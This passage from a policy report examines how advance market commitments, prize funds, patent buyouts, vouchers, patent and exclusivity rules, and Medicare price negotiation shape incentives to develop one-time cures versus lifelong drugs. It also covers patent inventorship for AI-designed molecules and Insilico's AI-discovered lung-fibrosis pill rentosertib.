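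Insurance reduces all these effects, because a payer that covers everyone considers the average patient. But the payer usually negotiates after the company has spent its research money. In Kremer and Snyder's first example, suppose the company would otherwise sell the vaccine only to the ten high-risk people, for a total of $1,000. Buying for all 100 people adds $900 of value. If the payer and the company split that evenly, the company gets $1,450, less than the $1,900 the vaccine is worth. A company that expects this may never start. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it affects cures as much as vaccines. An advance market commitment avoids it by fixing the price before the company invests.

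### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus, a bacterium, is the leading cause of pneumonia. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries couldn't afford it, and it didn't protect against some of the strains common there. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy better vaccines. The scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries.

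Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020, *Advance Market Commitments*) helped to design the terms. A company signed a ten-year contract to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised *X* million a year received *X*/200 of the fund as a bonus on its first doses. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, so each was entitled to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The bonus doubled the price of roughly the first 64 million of the 300 million doses in each contract. At $3.50 a dose plus the bonus, each company would receive about $1.28 billion over ten years, or $4.25 a dose. The US government was paying $137 a dose in 2019.

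Tying the bonus to the quantity promised was important because if Gavi had just subsidized every dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

By the end of 2019 the programme had reached more than 215 million children in 60 countries, according to Gavi, and coverage in the countries it supports had passed the world average. Kremer and colleagues estimated that it saved about 700,000 lives, at an initial cost of $83 per year of healthy life gained. In 2020 a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, joined at $2 a dose. By then the lowest price from the first two had fallen to $2.90.

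The main criticism is that the vaccines were nearly finished before the scheme began. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), argues that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, not a lack of research. MSF also complains that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and that shortages from 2012 to 2014 delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. The final evaluation, published by Gavi, found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive had reported that the pledge was unlikely to hasten trials but might change companies' manufacturing plans.

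The commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine probably sped up its rollout in poor countries. Over a similar period, Gavi also bought a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, but without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. Kremer and colleagues estimate that 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine at the slower rotavirus pace. This is only one comparison, and according to Gavi's evaluation, demand might have been high anyway. It is fair evidence that a commitment can persuade companies to expand production and sell cheaply, but it can't show whether one would lead to an invention.

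MSF also thinks a lower price would have been enough. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the two companies would probably have taken less, since both stayed in at $2.90. But they calculate that offering $2 would have been a mistake if there was even a 4% chance of the companies refusing, because the vaccine was worth so much more than the saving. The 4% figure depends on how well the buyer could have spent the money elsewhere, but the same reasoning would apply to a very effective cure.

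### Promising to buy a cure nobody has invented

The WHO could write a detailed specification for the pneumococcal vaccine, covering efficacy, safety, dosing and packaging, because several candidates were already in late trials. An unknown cure is much harder to specify. In 2015, a buyer might have promised to pay for any single infusion that kept clotting factor in men with haemophilia A above a third of normal for a year. Roctavian would have qualified on its trial average, and the buyer would have owed money for a treatment whose effect faded and that few men wanted. Requiring ten years of proven benefit would avoid this mistake, but few companies could wait that long to be paid.

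Kremer and colleagues suggest that recipients should pay part of the price, especially for products that are still a long way off. The recipients' payment shows whether they want the product, as well as whether it meets the specification. A commitment could also pay only for patients who choose the treatment, and Roctavian would then have cost the buyer very little.

The buyer also has to pick a price without knowing how good other treatments will be by the time a cure is ready. It could pay a high price for the first patients in return for a low price afterwards, as Gavi did. For example, it might promise $150,000 each for the first 10,000 patients, a total of $1.5 billion, if the company agrees to treat everyone after that for $20,000 each.

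The promise has to be large to influence early research. For a company with a 10% chance of success and ten years of work left, that $1.5 billion is worth only about $58 million today at a 10% discount rate. For a company with a 70% chance and two years left, it is worth about $870 million. A commitment of this size would appeal mostly to companies whose products are nearly finished, as the pneumococcal one did. The buyer could offer several times as much for a distant cure and would pay nothing if none arrived. Dividing the money among several suppliers gives the buyer some protection against shortages but reduces the reward for finishing first, so the total would have to be even larger.

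A company starting work today must also decide whether to trust a government's promise to pay in ten years. Shorter promises are easier to believe. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it. They did so within five months. A longer promise needs a binding contract, not just established practice, and preferably a third party to hold the money. Kremer and Snyder point out that the United States had something like a standing commitment for vaccines, because public programmes almost always paid for those that a federal advisory committee recommended. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of that committee.

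Politics also favours products close to completion, because the companies developing them lobby hardest and politicians get little credit for a cure that arrives after they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for products that are close and some for distant ones.

### A prize fund in place of high prices

Members of Congress have introduced bills since 2005 to create a medical innovation prize fund. Anyone could make copies of a new drug as soon as regulators approved it, so it would sell for little more than it cost to make. The developer would instead receive payments from the fund, based partly on how much the drug improved people's health. Under the early bills, payments for a drug could last up to ten years.

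The fund would suit one-time cures well if it paid for each year a patient stayed healthy. In the earlier example of a disease with a million existing patients, yearly sales of the cure fell by about four-fifths over a decade, but the total number of people cured rose to 1.1 million. The developer's income would rise with that total, as it would for a lifelong drug, and would fall if the effect wore off. Payer turnover wouldn't matter, because one fund would cover the whole country.

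The latest version comes from Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a US group that campaigns for cheaper medicines. Love (2026), in *Proposals for Reforms*, recommends a fund of 0.6% of US GDP, which insurers and public programmes would pay for in proportion to their size. Love puts this at $208 billion a year, or more than $4 billion for each new drug approved. That looks slightly high, because another part of the plan implies a GDP of about $32 trillion, and 0.6% of that is about $190 billion. Between 2% and 5% of the rewards would go to people whom an expert panel judged to have helped a product succeed by openly sharing knowledge, data or materials.

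Rewarding early research is harder because nobody can yet measure its effect on patients. Love describes an older proposal that would require employers to contribute about $200 a year to research, presumably for each employee, and let them choose among competing non-profit funds. Funds that backed useful work would attract more money.

KEI would introduce the system gradually. The government would first cap all exclusivity at 14 years and start paying some rewards. It would then shorten exclusivity and increase the rewards each year until exclusivity disappeared. Love argues that this removes the main obstacle, which has always been getting from one system to the other.

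The change would reduce income from cures less than income from lifelong drugs. If exclusivity fell from 12 years to six in the same example, the cure would lose 25% of the courses it sells before copies arrive, and the lifelong drug would lose 64% of its patient-years. The cure's price would also fall, because the lifelong drug it spares payers from buying would soon become cheap. By the formula used earlier, a payer would offer about $151,000 instead of $228,000. Before any payments from the fund, the cure would lose about half its income, which is still less than the lifelong drug would lose.

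A fund of fixed size makes each reward uncertain, however. If the number of new drugs doubled, the average reward would fall from about $4 billion to $2 billion. That might be fair if AI had also halved the cost of developing them, but trials make up much of that cost and may not get cheaper as quickly as discovery. Companies would also have to trust Congress not to cut the fund after they had given up the value of their patents. Congress has shown little interest in the idea, and ten legislative proposals since 2011 have been only for a study of it.

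Starting with one area of medicine would be easier. Antibiotics have the broadest support, and Andrew Witty suggested rare diseases when he was head of GSK. Senator Bernie Sanders once introduced a bill for an HIV fund. But Love warns that a fund for a single disease can outlive its purpose. A hepatitis C fund would have done so, because there was little left to reward once cheap cures existed.

### Buying the patent

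In 1998 Michael Kremer proposed that governments buy patents and let anyone use them. The government would auction the patent to find out what other companies would pay for it, then offer the owner that amount plus a markup, because an invention is usually worth more to society than to its owner. If the auction valued the patent at $400 million and the government doubled that, the inventor would get $800 million and copies could go on sale at once. To make companies bid seriously, the government would occasionally sell the patent to the winning bidder, perhaps one time in ten. The owner could refuse to sell.

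With a buyout, the government doesn't have to specify a cure in advance, because it can wait for trial results. But the bidders would know less than the owner about how long the effect was likely to last. Buying out a successful cure would also be expensive. Judging by later sales, a fair offer in 2014 for worldwide rights to Gilead's hepatitis C drugs would have been tens of billions of dollars, even without a markup.

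Buying the patent on a gene therapy may not be enough to allow competition, since a competitor also needs to know how to make it. Love wants Congress to require companies to hand over cell lines, manufacturing instructions and test methods when exclusivity ends. A buyout of a gene therapy would need similar terms from the start.

Love also suggests using buyouts when several companies sell similar drugs. The government would buy the rights to one drug and allow copies, forcing the other companies to cut their prices. By 2019, when three companies sold hepatitis C cures, a buyout might have been cheap. Using buyouts this way regularly, though, would discourage companies from developing a second or third cure, because the government could wipe out their sales by paying a competitor. Kremer's proposal dealt with similar drugs together for this reason.

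### Vouchers for rare childhood diseases

The United States already gives a kind of prize to companies that develop drugs for rare childhood diseases. When the FDA approves a qualifying drug, the company receives a priority review voucher, which it can use or sell. The voucher entitles its holder to a faster review of any other drug, which the FDA aims to complete in six months instead of ten. A drug that would bring in $1 billion a year gains about $330 million of sales by arriving four months earlier. Being first to market can matter as well. Regeneron and Sanofi used a voucher they bought from BioMarin to get their PCSK9 injection approved a month before Amgen's Repatha.

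Congress created the programme in 2012 and let it lapse in December 2024. It revived the programme in February 2026 and extended it to September 2029. Prices have varied a good deal:

| Year of sale | Seller | What earned the voucher | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | BioMarin | Enzyme for Morquio A syndrome | $67.5 million |
| 2015 | United Therapeutics | Antibody for neuroblastoma | $350 million |
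| 2018 | Spark | Gene therapy for a retinal disease | $110 million |
| 2024 | PTC Therapeutics | Gene therapy for AADC deficiency | $150 million |
| 2025 | Abeona | Gene therapy for a skin disease | $155 million |

By early 2026 the price had reached about $200 million, probably because the lapse had made vouchers scarce.

A voucher is worth the same however many patients the drug treats, so it helps most with the rarest diseases. A $150 million voucher adds $750,000 per patient for a company that expects to treat 200 children, but only $30,000 per patient for one that expects to treat 5,000. The money arrives soon after approval and doesn't depend on insurers. Spark's sale of its voucher covered more than a quarter of the $400 million it spent on its therapy. But a small company that relies on getting a voucher can be left in difficulty if the FDA refuses it one, as bluebird was.

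The law doesn't require the company to lower its price in return for the voucher, and the voucher's value doesn't depend on how good the cure is. Evidence that vouchers lead to more drugs is thin. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the few existing studies had found little or no effect, although the companies it interviewed said vouchers had been a factor in their decisions.

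### Who decides what a cure is worth

Critics of prizes and commitments object that officials have to decide what an invention is worth, often before it exists, and will get it wrong. With a patent, the company sets a price and finds out whether anyone will pay it.

Drug sales are a poor test of value because patients rarely pay the full price. Public payers already judge what drugs are worth, and the NHS does so even for antibiotics it hopes not to use. Some of the proposals also leave much of this judgment to others. A patent auction relies on companies' bids, and buyers set the price of a voucher. A prize fund has a fixed total, which is divided according to measured results. For an advance commitment, erring on the high side is often sensible, since overpaying for a cure usually does less harm than not getting one.

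The objection is strongest against a lump sum paid on approval, which Pfizer's Beqvez would have earned although no paying patient ever received it. Paying for each patient treated, or for each year of good health, leaves the developer with the risk that nobody wants the product. Even then, somebody has to choose the amount, and companies will lobby over it.

KEI's plan has no separate scheme for drugs found with AI, and the proposed US subscription payments for antibiotics don't depend on how a company found the drug. There seems little reason to treat drugs found with AI differently, since a cure is worth the same to patients however it was found. But faster discovery would make existing kinds of promise more effective. If AI cut the wait for the $1.5 billion commitment from ten years to seven, its value to a company starting out would rise from about $58 million to $77 million, even if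 the chance of success stayed at 10%.

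## Patents, exclusivity and price negotiation

Few governments offer prizes or advance commitments, so most companies depend on patents and the extra protection they get under drug law. No US rule treats cures as a separate class, but the rules can still favour cures over lifelong drugs, or the reverse, because the two earn money at different times and may need trials of different lengths.

### Why long trials shorten a patent

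A patent lasts 20 years from filing. Companies usually file before trials in patients begin, because a rival might file first or the molecule might become public, which could make it unpatentable. The trials then use up part of the 20 years. US law extends the patent by half a year for each year of trials, but by no more than five years, and the extended patent can't last more than 14 years after approval.

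The table assumes that a company files for a patent two years before trials start, and it ignores FDA review time. The last column follows a model in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), by Budish, Roin and Williams. That column assumes each year of a drug's use is worth 5% less than the year before, because of discounting and the risk that something better will replace the drug. *L* years of protection then cover a share 1 − 0.95^*L* of the drug's lifetime value.

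| Years of trials | Protection left at approval | With the extension | Share of lifetime value covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 years | 14 years | 51% |
| 8 | 10 years | 14 years | 51% |
| 12 | 6 years | 11 years | 43% |
| 16 | 2 years | 7 years | 30% |

The patent extension makes up for trials of up to eight years. Beyond ten years, the company loses a full year of protected sales for each extra year of trials. Some drop in investment is reasonable when trials are long, because society also prefers drugs to arrive sooner, but the company's reward falls faster than the drug's value.

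### Missing trials for early cancers

Cancer is a good test of this because companies usually have to show that a drug extends life, which takes longer when patients survive longer. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for a three-year trial in men whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in men with early cancer.

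To see whether this was typical, they matched the institute's registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records, sorting both into 201 patient groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, and just over 6,000 for cancers that hadn't, which had a rate of about 70%. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, or about 11% fewer after adjusting for the number of patients.

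Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers attract less research because they offer fewer promising ideas for drugs. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts blood counts as a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure that stands in for survival. These blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of trials didn't fall as survival rose. Where patients died quickly, so that a surrogate saved little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, so they don't seem to attract research just because they are easier to study. From this comparison, the paper estimates that cutting a year from a drug's development raises research on it by 7% to 23%.

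Public funders don't depend on patents, but they also favor quick results. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Public bodies paid for nearly all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that ran for more than 20 years. However, the registry doesn't list a sponsor for about half of all trials, and public funders may have been filling gaps that companies left.

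Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost 890,000 years of life because most cancers lacked the quick trials that blood cancers had. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, with a margin of error from $7 billion to $172 billion. Faster trials would have helped patients under any rules, so this figure isn't the cost of the patent system. The study also can't separate the effects of patents from those of managers' impatience, and Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, says the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents". Shorter trials would help in either case, while starting the patent term later would help only if patents are part of the problem.

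### Cures that have to last

A trial of six months or a year will often show that a lifelong drug works while patients take it, but a trial of a cure has to show that the effect lasts. If the early trials of a cure took four years and regulators then wanted ten years of results, the cure would reach the market with nine years of protection instead of 14.

So far regulators have rarely required long follow-up before approving a cure. For hepatitis C, the FDA accepted the absence of detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment. It approved Casgevy on one to two years of patient results, and it wants gene-editing companies to follow patients for 15 years but lets them sell the treatment in the meantime. Roctavian is the main exception, because the FDA's demand for two-year results delayed its approval by almost three years. The patent term has therefore given most cures neither an advantage nor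 a disadvantage against long-term treatments. However, quick approval leaves payers unsure how long a cure will last.

The patent term is a bigger problem for one-time treatments that prevent disease far in the future. Lower LDL cholesterol is an accepted surrogate, so a cholesterol edit could win approval without a trial that counts heart attacks. Most diseases have no surrogate as good. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) describes a formal FDA programme for approving surrogates that any company can use. Through this programme, the FDA accepted bone density for osteoporosis in December 2025, after an effort that began in 2013, and only four more surrogates were in progress. Bad surrogates also do harm. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein from the brain, although several trials had shown that clearing the protein did not reliably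 slow the disease. The gain in speed can also be small. Measuring how long tumours take to grow, instead of how long patients live, shortened cancer drug studies by an average of 11 months, according to the medical news site the limbic. The gain should be larger for diseases that progress slowly.

### Protection that starts at approval

The FDA also keeps copies of a drug off the market for a set period after approval, regardless of its patents. New small molecules (including most pills) get five years, and biologics (including antibodies and gene therapies) get 12. For an orphan drug, meaning one for a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, the FDA won't approve the same drug for the same disease from another company for seven years. These periods run alongside any patents, so they matter most when a patent is weak or about to expire. Because they start at approval, long trials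 don't shorten them.

How much a company loses when its protection ends depends on when it makes its sales. The next table uses the earlier example of a disease with a million existing patients and 30,000 new ones a year. It shows what share of its 14-year sales each kind of drug has made by certain dates, assuming a constant price and 14 years of protection in all. The Medicare dates come from the negotiation programme described below.

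| Years on the market | What can happen then | One-time cure | Lifelong drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | FDA protection ends for a small molecule | 64% | 22% |
| 7 | FDA protection ends for an orphan drug | 76% | 37% |
| 9 | Medicare can set the price of a small molecule | 84% | 53% |
| 12 | FDA protection ends for a biologic | 94% | 80% |
| 13 | Medicare can set the price of a biologic | 97% | 90% |

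If copies arrived after five years, the cure would lose about a third of its sales and the lifelong drug more than three-quarters. The gap is narrower for a disease with no backlog of patients, such as SMA in newborns, where a cure would make 36% of its sales in the first five years and a lifelong drug 14%. Gene therapies may never face copies, and the price of a one-time treatment can already include payment for the years after protection ends.

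Extra protection at the end of a drug's life has the opposite effect, because it helps lifelong drugs most. A company that tests a drug in children at the FDA's request gets six more months of exclusivity. Love says such trials can cost less than $10 million, and that the extra six months preserved more than $2 billion of revenue for Plavix, a blood thinner. In the example, an extra half-year adds about 1% to the cure's sales and 5% to the lifelong drug's.

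### Medicare's negotiated prices

Since the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Medicare has negotiated prices for some of the drugs it spends most on that have no generic or biosimilar competitor. A small molecule becomes eligible seven years after approval and a biologic after 11. The new price takes effect nearly two years after Medicare selects the drug, which gives the nine and 13 years in the table. Prices from the latest round start in 2028 (CMS, *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*) and will cut spending on 13 drugs by an estimated 45%, or $9.2 billion (Robinson, 2026, *Medicare Announces Price Cuts for 13 Costly Drugs*). Companies have repeatedly challenged the programme in court, but CMS wrote it into its regulations in November 2026 (Kansteiner, 2026, *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*).

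Medicare price negotiation would have had little effect on Gilead's hepatitis C drugs. If the law had existed when the FDA approved Sovaldi in December 2013, a negotiated price could have taken effect in January 2023 at the earliest. By then Gilead had made most of its hepatitis C sales. Medicare probably wouldn't have selected Sovaldi anyway, because its spending on the drug had fallen so far. Sales of a drug that the same patients took for life would have been near their peak.

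Cures that Medicaid largely pays for, such as those for sickle cell disease, are even less exposed to price negotiation, because Medicare chooses which drugs to negotiate based on its own spending. Medicaid's mandatory rebates still apply to these cures.

Orphan drugs can be exempt from price negotiation however much Medicare spends on them. Under the 2022 law, a drug lost the exemption if it had orphan status for more than one rare disease. Under a law passed in July 2025, a drug stays exempt as long as every approved use is for a rare disease. Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease and beta-thalassaemia, qualifies only under the new rule. If an exempt drug later wins approval for a common disease, the seven or 11 years before it can be selected for negotiation now start at that later approval. A gene-editing treatment approved for a rare disease in 2030 and a common one in 2036 would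 face a negotiated price from about 2049 instead of 2043.

Lifelong drugs gain more than cures from the wider exemption, because more of their sales come after Medicare could have begun negotiating the price. Darzalex, Johnson & Johnson's drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, had sales of $8.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Love, more than ten years after its approval. It also treats a second rare disease, which would have disqualified it from the exemption under the old rule.

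The timetable gives some one-time treatments an advantage over their closest rivals. The FDA classifies gene-editing infusions as biologics, but it classifies injections that silence a gene with RNA as small molecules. Lilly is developing one of each for the same gene. Its gene-editing infusion, VERVE-201, would have four more years than its RNA injection, solbinsiran, before Medicare could negotiate its price, and seven more years of FDA exclusivity.

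Negotiation can also reduce the reward for a cure indirectly, by lowering the price of the lifelong drug it would replace. Robinson reports that Medicare's price for Biktarvy, Gilead's daily HIV pill, will be $2,600 a month from 2028, a cut of 37%. A year's supply will fall from about $49,500 to $31,200, so an HIV cure would save Medicare $18,300 less per patient each year. A newcomer therefore couldn't charge as much for a cure. But Gilead, which expects the cut to reduce its sales by about $1.5 billion, would give up less revenue by replacing the pill.

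Another price rule ties Medicare's payments to prices abroad. Under the GLOBE model, makers of certain drugs given by doctors, including cancer drugs, will pay Medicare rebates based on net prices in 19 countries. The model starts on 1 January 2027 in areas with a quarter of the patients (Grossi 2026, *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model to Test Lower Part B Drug Costs*). Officials had narrowed the plan (Bettelheim 2026, *The Trump administration's shrinking Medicare drug price experiment*). The industry's trade group sued in October to block it, arguing that CMS lacks the authority (Grossi 2026, *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B*). The rule applies to cures and lifelong drugs on the same terms. But if a low European price also lowered the US one, a company might not launch in Europe. Bluebird's withdrawal shows that makers of expensive one-time treatments are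 already close to making that choice.

### Subsidies for rare diseases

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gives companies a tax credit as well as exclusivity. The credit has covered 25% of the cost of qualifying trials since 2018, down from 50%. It applies to spending from the day the FDA grants orphan status to the day it approves the drug. Love calculates from Treasury estimates that the credit cost about $21 million per approved use from 2018 to 2025.

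The credit depends on what the trials cost, so it treats a cure and a lifelong drug alike. It is worth more per patient when a treatment reaches fewer people, at about $100,000 each for 200 patients and about $1,000 each for 20,000. The credit only reduces a tax bill, so a company with no profits has to save it for later years. That made it worth more to Vertex than to loss-making bluebird. Love wants to replace it with grants for drugs that would earn little, on condition that companies lower their prices or give up exclusivity once sales pass a set level.

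Santoro (2026), writing in the online magazine ProMarket, argues that cheaper discovery with AI is another reason to revisit the rules on orphan status. Companies that can generate drug candidates cheaply can apply for the status far more often, and they may find it easier to split a common disease into groups small enough to qualify. Santoro also questions the second way to qualify, which is to show that the company can't expect to recover its costs from US sales. Congress wrote that test when discovery was much more expensive.

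The worry about splitting diseases is the more serious one, because companies seldom use the cost test and trials make up most of the cost. But splitting isn't new. Love finds that 7% of new drugs approved in 2000 had orphan status, compared with 53% from 2020 to 2025, and AI can explain little of that rise. The FDA accepts a subgroup only if a medical reason makes the drug unsuitable for everyone else with the disease. A gene edit that repairs a single mutation genuinely meets that requirement, so a stricter rule would have to avoid excluding the cures it ought to encourage.

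### Who invented a molecule designed with AI?

Only a human can be an inventor under US law. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced its 2024 guidance, classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same inventorship test to every invention. A person must have conceived the invention by forming "a specific, settled idea" of the complete solution, not just a goal or a research plan. Examiners should reject an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. The office also won't let a US application rely on the filing date of a foreign one that names only an AI system as inventor.

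This leaves open how much the person has to do. According to *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, it may now be enough to choose and interpret an AI system's results, adapt the system to the task or write an insightful prompt. The guidance binds examiners but not courts, so a court could still ask whether a chemist who picked one structure from a thousand conceived it or merely recognised it. Diogo Rau of Eli Lilly told Axios (2026) that the company's scientists have found ways to improve even its best AI-generated molecules, which keeps them patentable.

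The patent office normally assumes that the named inventors are the real ones, so a challenge is likely to come years later, when a company that wants to sell a copy of the drug attacks the patent in court. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document the human contribution and set up procedures for identifying the inventors. In practice, that means keeping dated records of what scientists asked the system for, which limits they set, why they chose one candidate over the others and what they changed in the laboratory. For NG1, the antibiotic designed at MIT, such records would cover how the researchers chose the starting fragment and which molecules to make.

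Europe also requires a human inventor. The European Patent Office's board of appeal confirmed this in 2021 by rejecting applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, and Britain's Supreme Court ruled the same way in 2023. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2024 that an applicant can mention the AI system's part as long as the application names a person as the inventor. The European Patent Office doesn't check whether the named person really was the inventor, so poor records are probably a smaller risk there than in the United States.

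These rules are the same for cures and lifelong drugs, but the maker of a lifelong drug would lose more if its patent failed, because the drug would have more sales left at the time of the court case. Those remaining sales also give makers of copies a stronger reason to bring the case.

### Molecules that somebody has already published

AI could also undermine patents by adding vast numbers of molecules to the public record. A molecule must be new to be patentable, and a single earlier publication anywhere in the world can prevent a patent, even if nobody had made the molecule or knew what it was good for. Chemists at the University of Bern had listed 166 billion possible small molecules by 2012, and the programs that designed NG1 generated millions. If companies or universities published such lists online, they could block patents on the few molecules in them that turn out to be valuable.

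In the United States, a structure on a published list normally counts against a later patent only if a skilled chemist could have made the molecule from what the public knew at the time. Many AI-generated structures fail that test, including most of those that the MIT chemists tried to make. But AI is getting better at planning how to make molecules, so more of them may count in future. A company can also block its own patent by publishing a structure before filing. US law gives inventors a year to file after publishing their own work, while European law generally requires them to file first.

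A company that can't patent a molecule can still patent a new medical use for it, a dose or a way of making it, though these patents are usually weaker. If a lifelong drug has several uses and the patent covers only one, another company can win approval to sell a copy for the others, and doctors may then prescribe the copy for everything. A cure with only one use is safer, because there is no other use for which a copy could be approved.

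If patents on AI-designed molecules became unreliable, FDA protection would fill much of the gap for biologics, which get 12 years regardless of patents, and some of it for orphan drugs. It would do least for pills for common diseases, which get five years in the United States, although European law has long given new drugs about ten. Five years could be enough for a pill that cures a large group of waiting patients. In the example, the cure would still make 64% of the sales it would make with 14 years of protection, compared with 22% for the lifelong pill. Unreliable patents would therefore give US companies more reason to look for cures, and also to choose biologics and rare diseases.

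Companies would also have less reason to develop any new pill for a common disease. Budish and colleagues argue for giving all drugs the kind of protection biologics have, which starts at approval. That would make up for long trials and for patents lost to published lists. But lengthening protection from five years to 12 would raise protected sales of the cure in the example by about half, and those of the lifelong drug more than threefold. Both would be worth developing more often, and the lifelong drug would benefit more.

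## What AI makes cheaper and which drugs firms develop with it

US law treats a drug found with AI much like any other, provided that a person invented it. AI has mainly changed the cost of finding candidate drugs. The clearest example is rentosertib, a pill for lung scarring. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule that targets it. Patients take the pill every day, which may mean that Insilico preferred a lifelong drug because it would sell for longer.

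### How Insilico found rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The main drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico looked for a better target. Its software analysed gene activity in tissue from patients, mapped how the proteins involved affect each other, and searched papers, grants and trial records for links to the disease. The team limited the search to kinases, a large family of enzymes, and filtered for ones that a pill could block and that were new as targets for the disease. The top result was TNIK, which cancer researchers already knew but nobody had studied as a target in IPF.

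A second program used published images of TNIK's structure to design molecules that fit the pocket where the enzyme binds its fuel. The team asked for molecules that would also reach into a cavity behind the pocket. That cavity varies more between kinases than the pocket does, so a drug that fills it is less likely to block the wrong enzyme. The first molecules blocked TNIK strongly but dissolved poorly, and liver tissue broke them down too quickly. Further rounds of design fixed these problems and produced rentosertib.

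All this took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it usually needs 12 to 18 months and makes 60 to 200 molecules per project, while the traditional route takes two and a half to four years. It has named 31 candidates so far, and regulators have cleared 13 for human trials. Santoro puts the cost of discovering rentosertib at $2.6 million, while *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a review, puts it at about $150,000. The two estimates probably count different things, and neither is likely to include the cost of building the software.

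### The trials so far

*AI Meets IPF* describes a mid-stage trial that Insilico ran at 22 sites in China after safety tests in healthy volunteers. The 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose (margin of error 11 to 186) and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 patients on placebo (margin of error from a fall of 116 to a rise of 76).

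The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small to show that the drug works. The two groups differed by about 119 millilitres, and their margins of error imply an uncertainty of roughly 125 either way in that difference, so chance could just about explain it. The measurement is also noisy. Before treatment began, one placebo patient's results differed by more than 600 millilitres between two tests, which is enough to move the average of a 17-person group by 35. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal, and the quality-of-life results were mostly inconclusive.

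The Phase 3 trial, which began dosing patients in September 2026, should settle the matter. Its 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. Insilico expects results in December 2029 and hopes for approval by September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Chinese doctors are leading the trial, so approval would probably come first in China. Insilico has planned a separate mid-stage trial of about 60 patients in the United States, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

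Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole project will take nearly 11 years if everything goes well. AI probably saved 1 to 2.5 years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the discovery stage, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

### Why rentosertib is a daily pill

IPF would be an odd choice for a company that wanted decades of repeat sales, because most patients are old and few live long after diagnosis. The existing drugs are also about to become cheaper as their patents expire, which will make them hard to displace, according to Drug Discovery News. However, patients can take rentosertib alongside them.

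A one-time cure for IPF would sell very well. Ren and colleagues cite a US rate of 6.8 new cases a year per 100,000 people, or roughly 20,000 patients a year. At the $228,000 price in the earlier example, curing them all would bring in more than $4.5 billion a year. IPF would also have the steady supply of new patients that the Goldman Sachs analysts recommended.

Biology better explains why rentosertib is a daily pill. Nobody knows what triggers the scarring, or what a one-time treatment would therefore have to remove. Rentosertib blocks TNIK, an enzyme that helps drive the scarring, but the enzyme starts working again when the drug leaves the body. Switching TNIK off permanently could be dangerous because it has several functions in the body, and researchers have linked an inherited loss of its gene to intellectual disability.

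Insilico's tools also narrowed its options. The company searched only for proteins that a pill could block, and its design program produces only small molecules. A pill can cure an infection by stopping the virus or bacterium from multiplying, as Gilead's did. But when the patient's own cells cause the disease, the patient usually has to keep taking the pill. Insilico had therefore, in effect, chosen a repeated treatment before its software identified a target. Revenue may have influenced that choice, but the software is also best at designing small molecules.

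### Other AI drugs in late trials

No official registry records which drugs companies found with AI, and there seems to be no published count of how many are one-time treatments. The table lists some of the most advanced AI-discovered drugs, mostly from a consultancy's survey, IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

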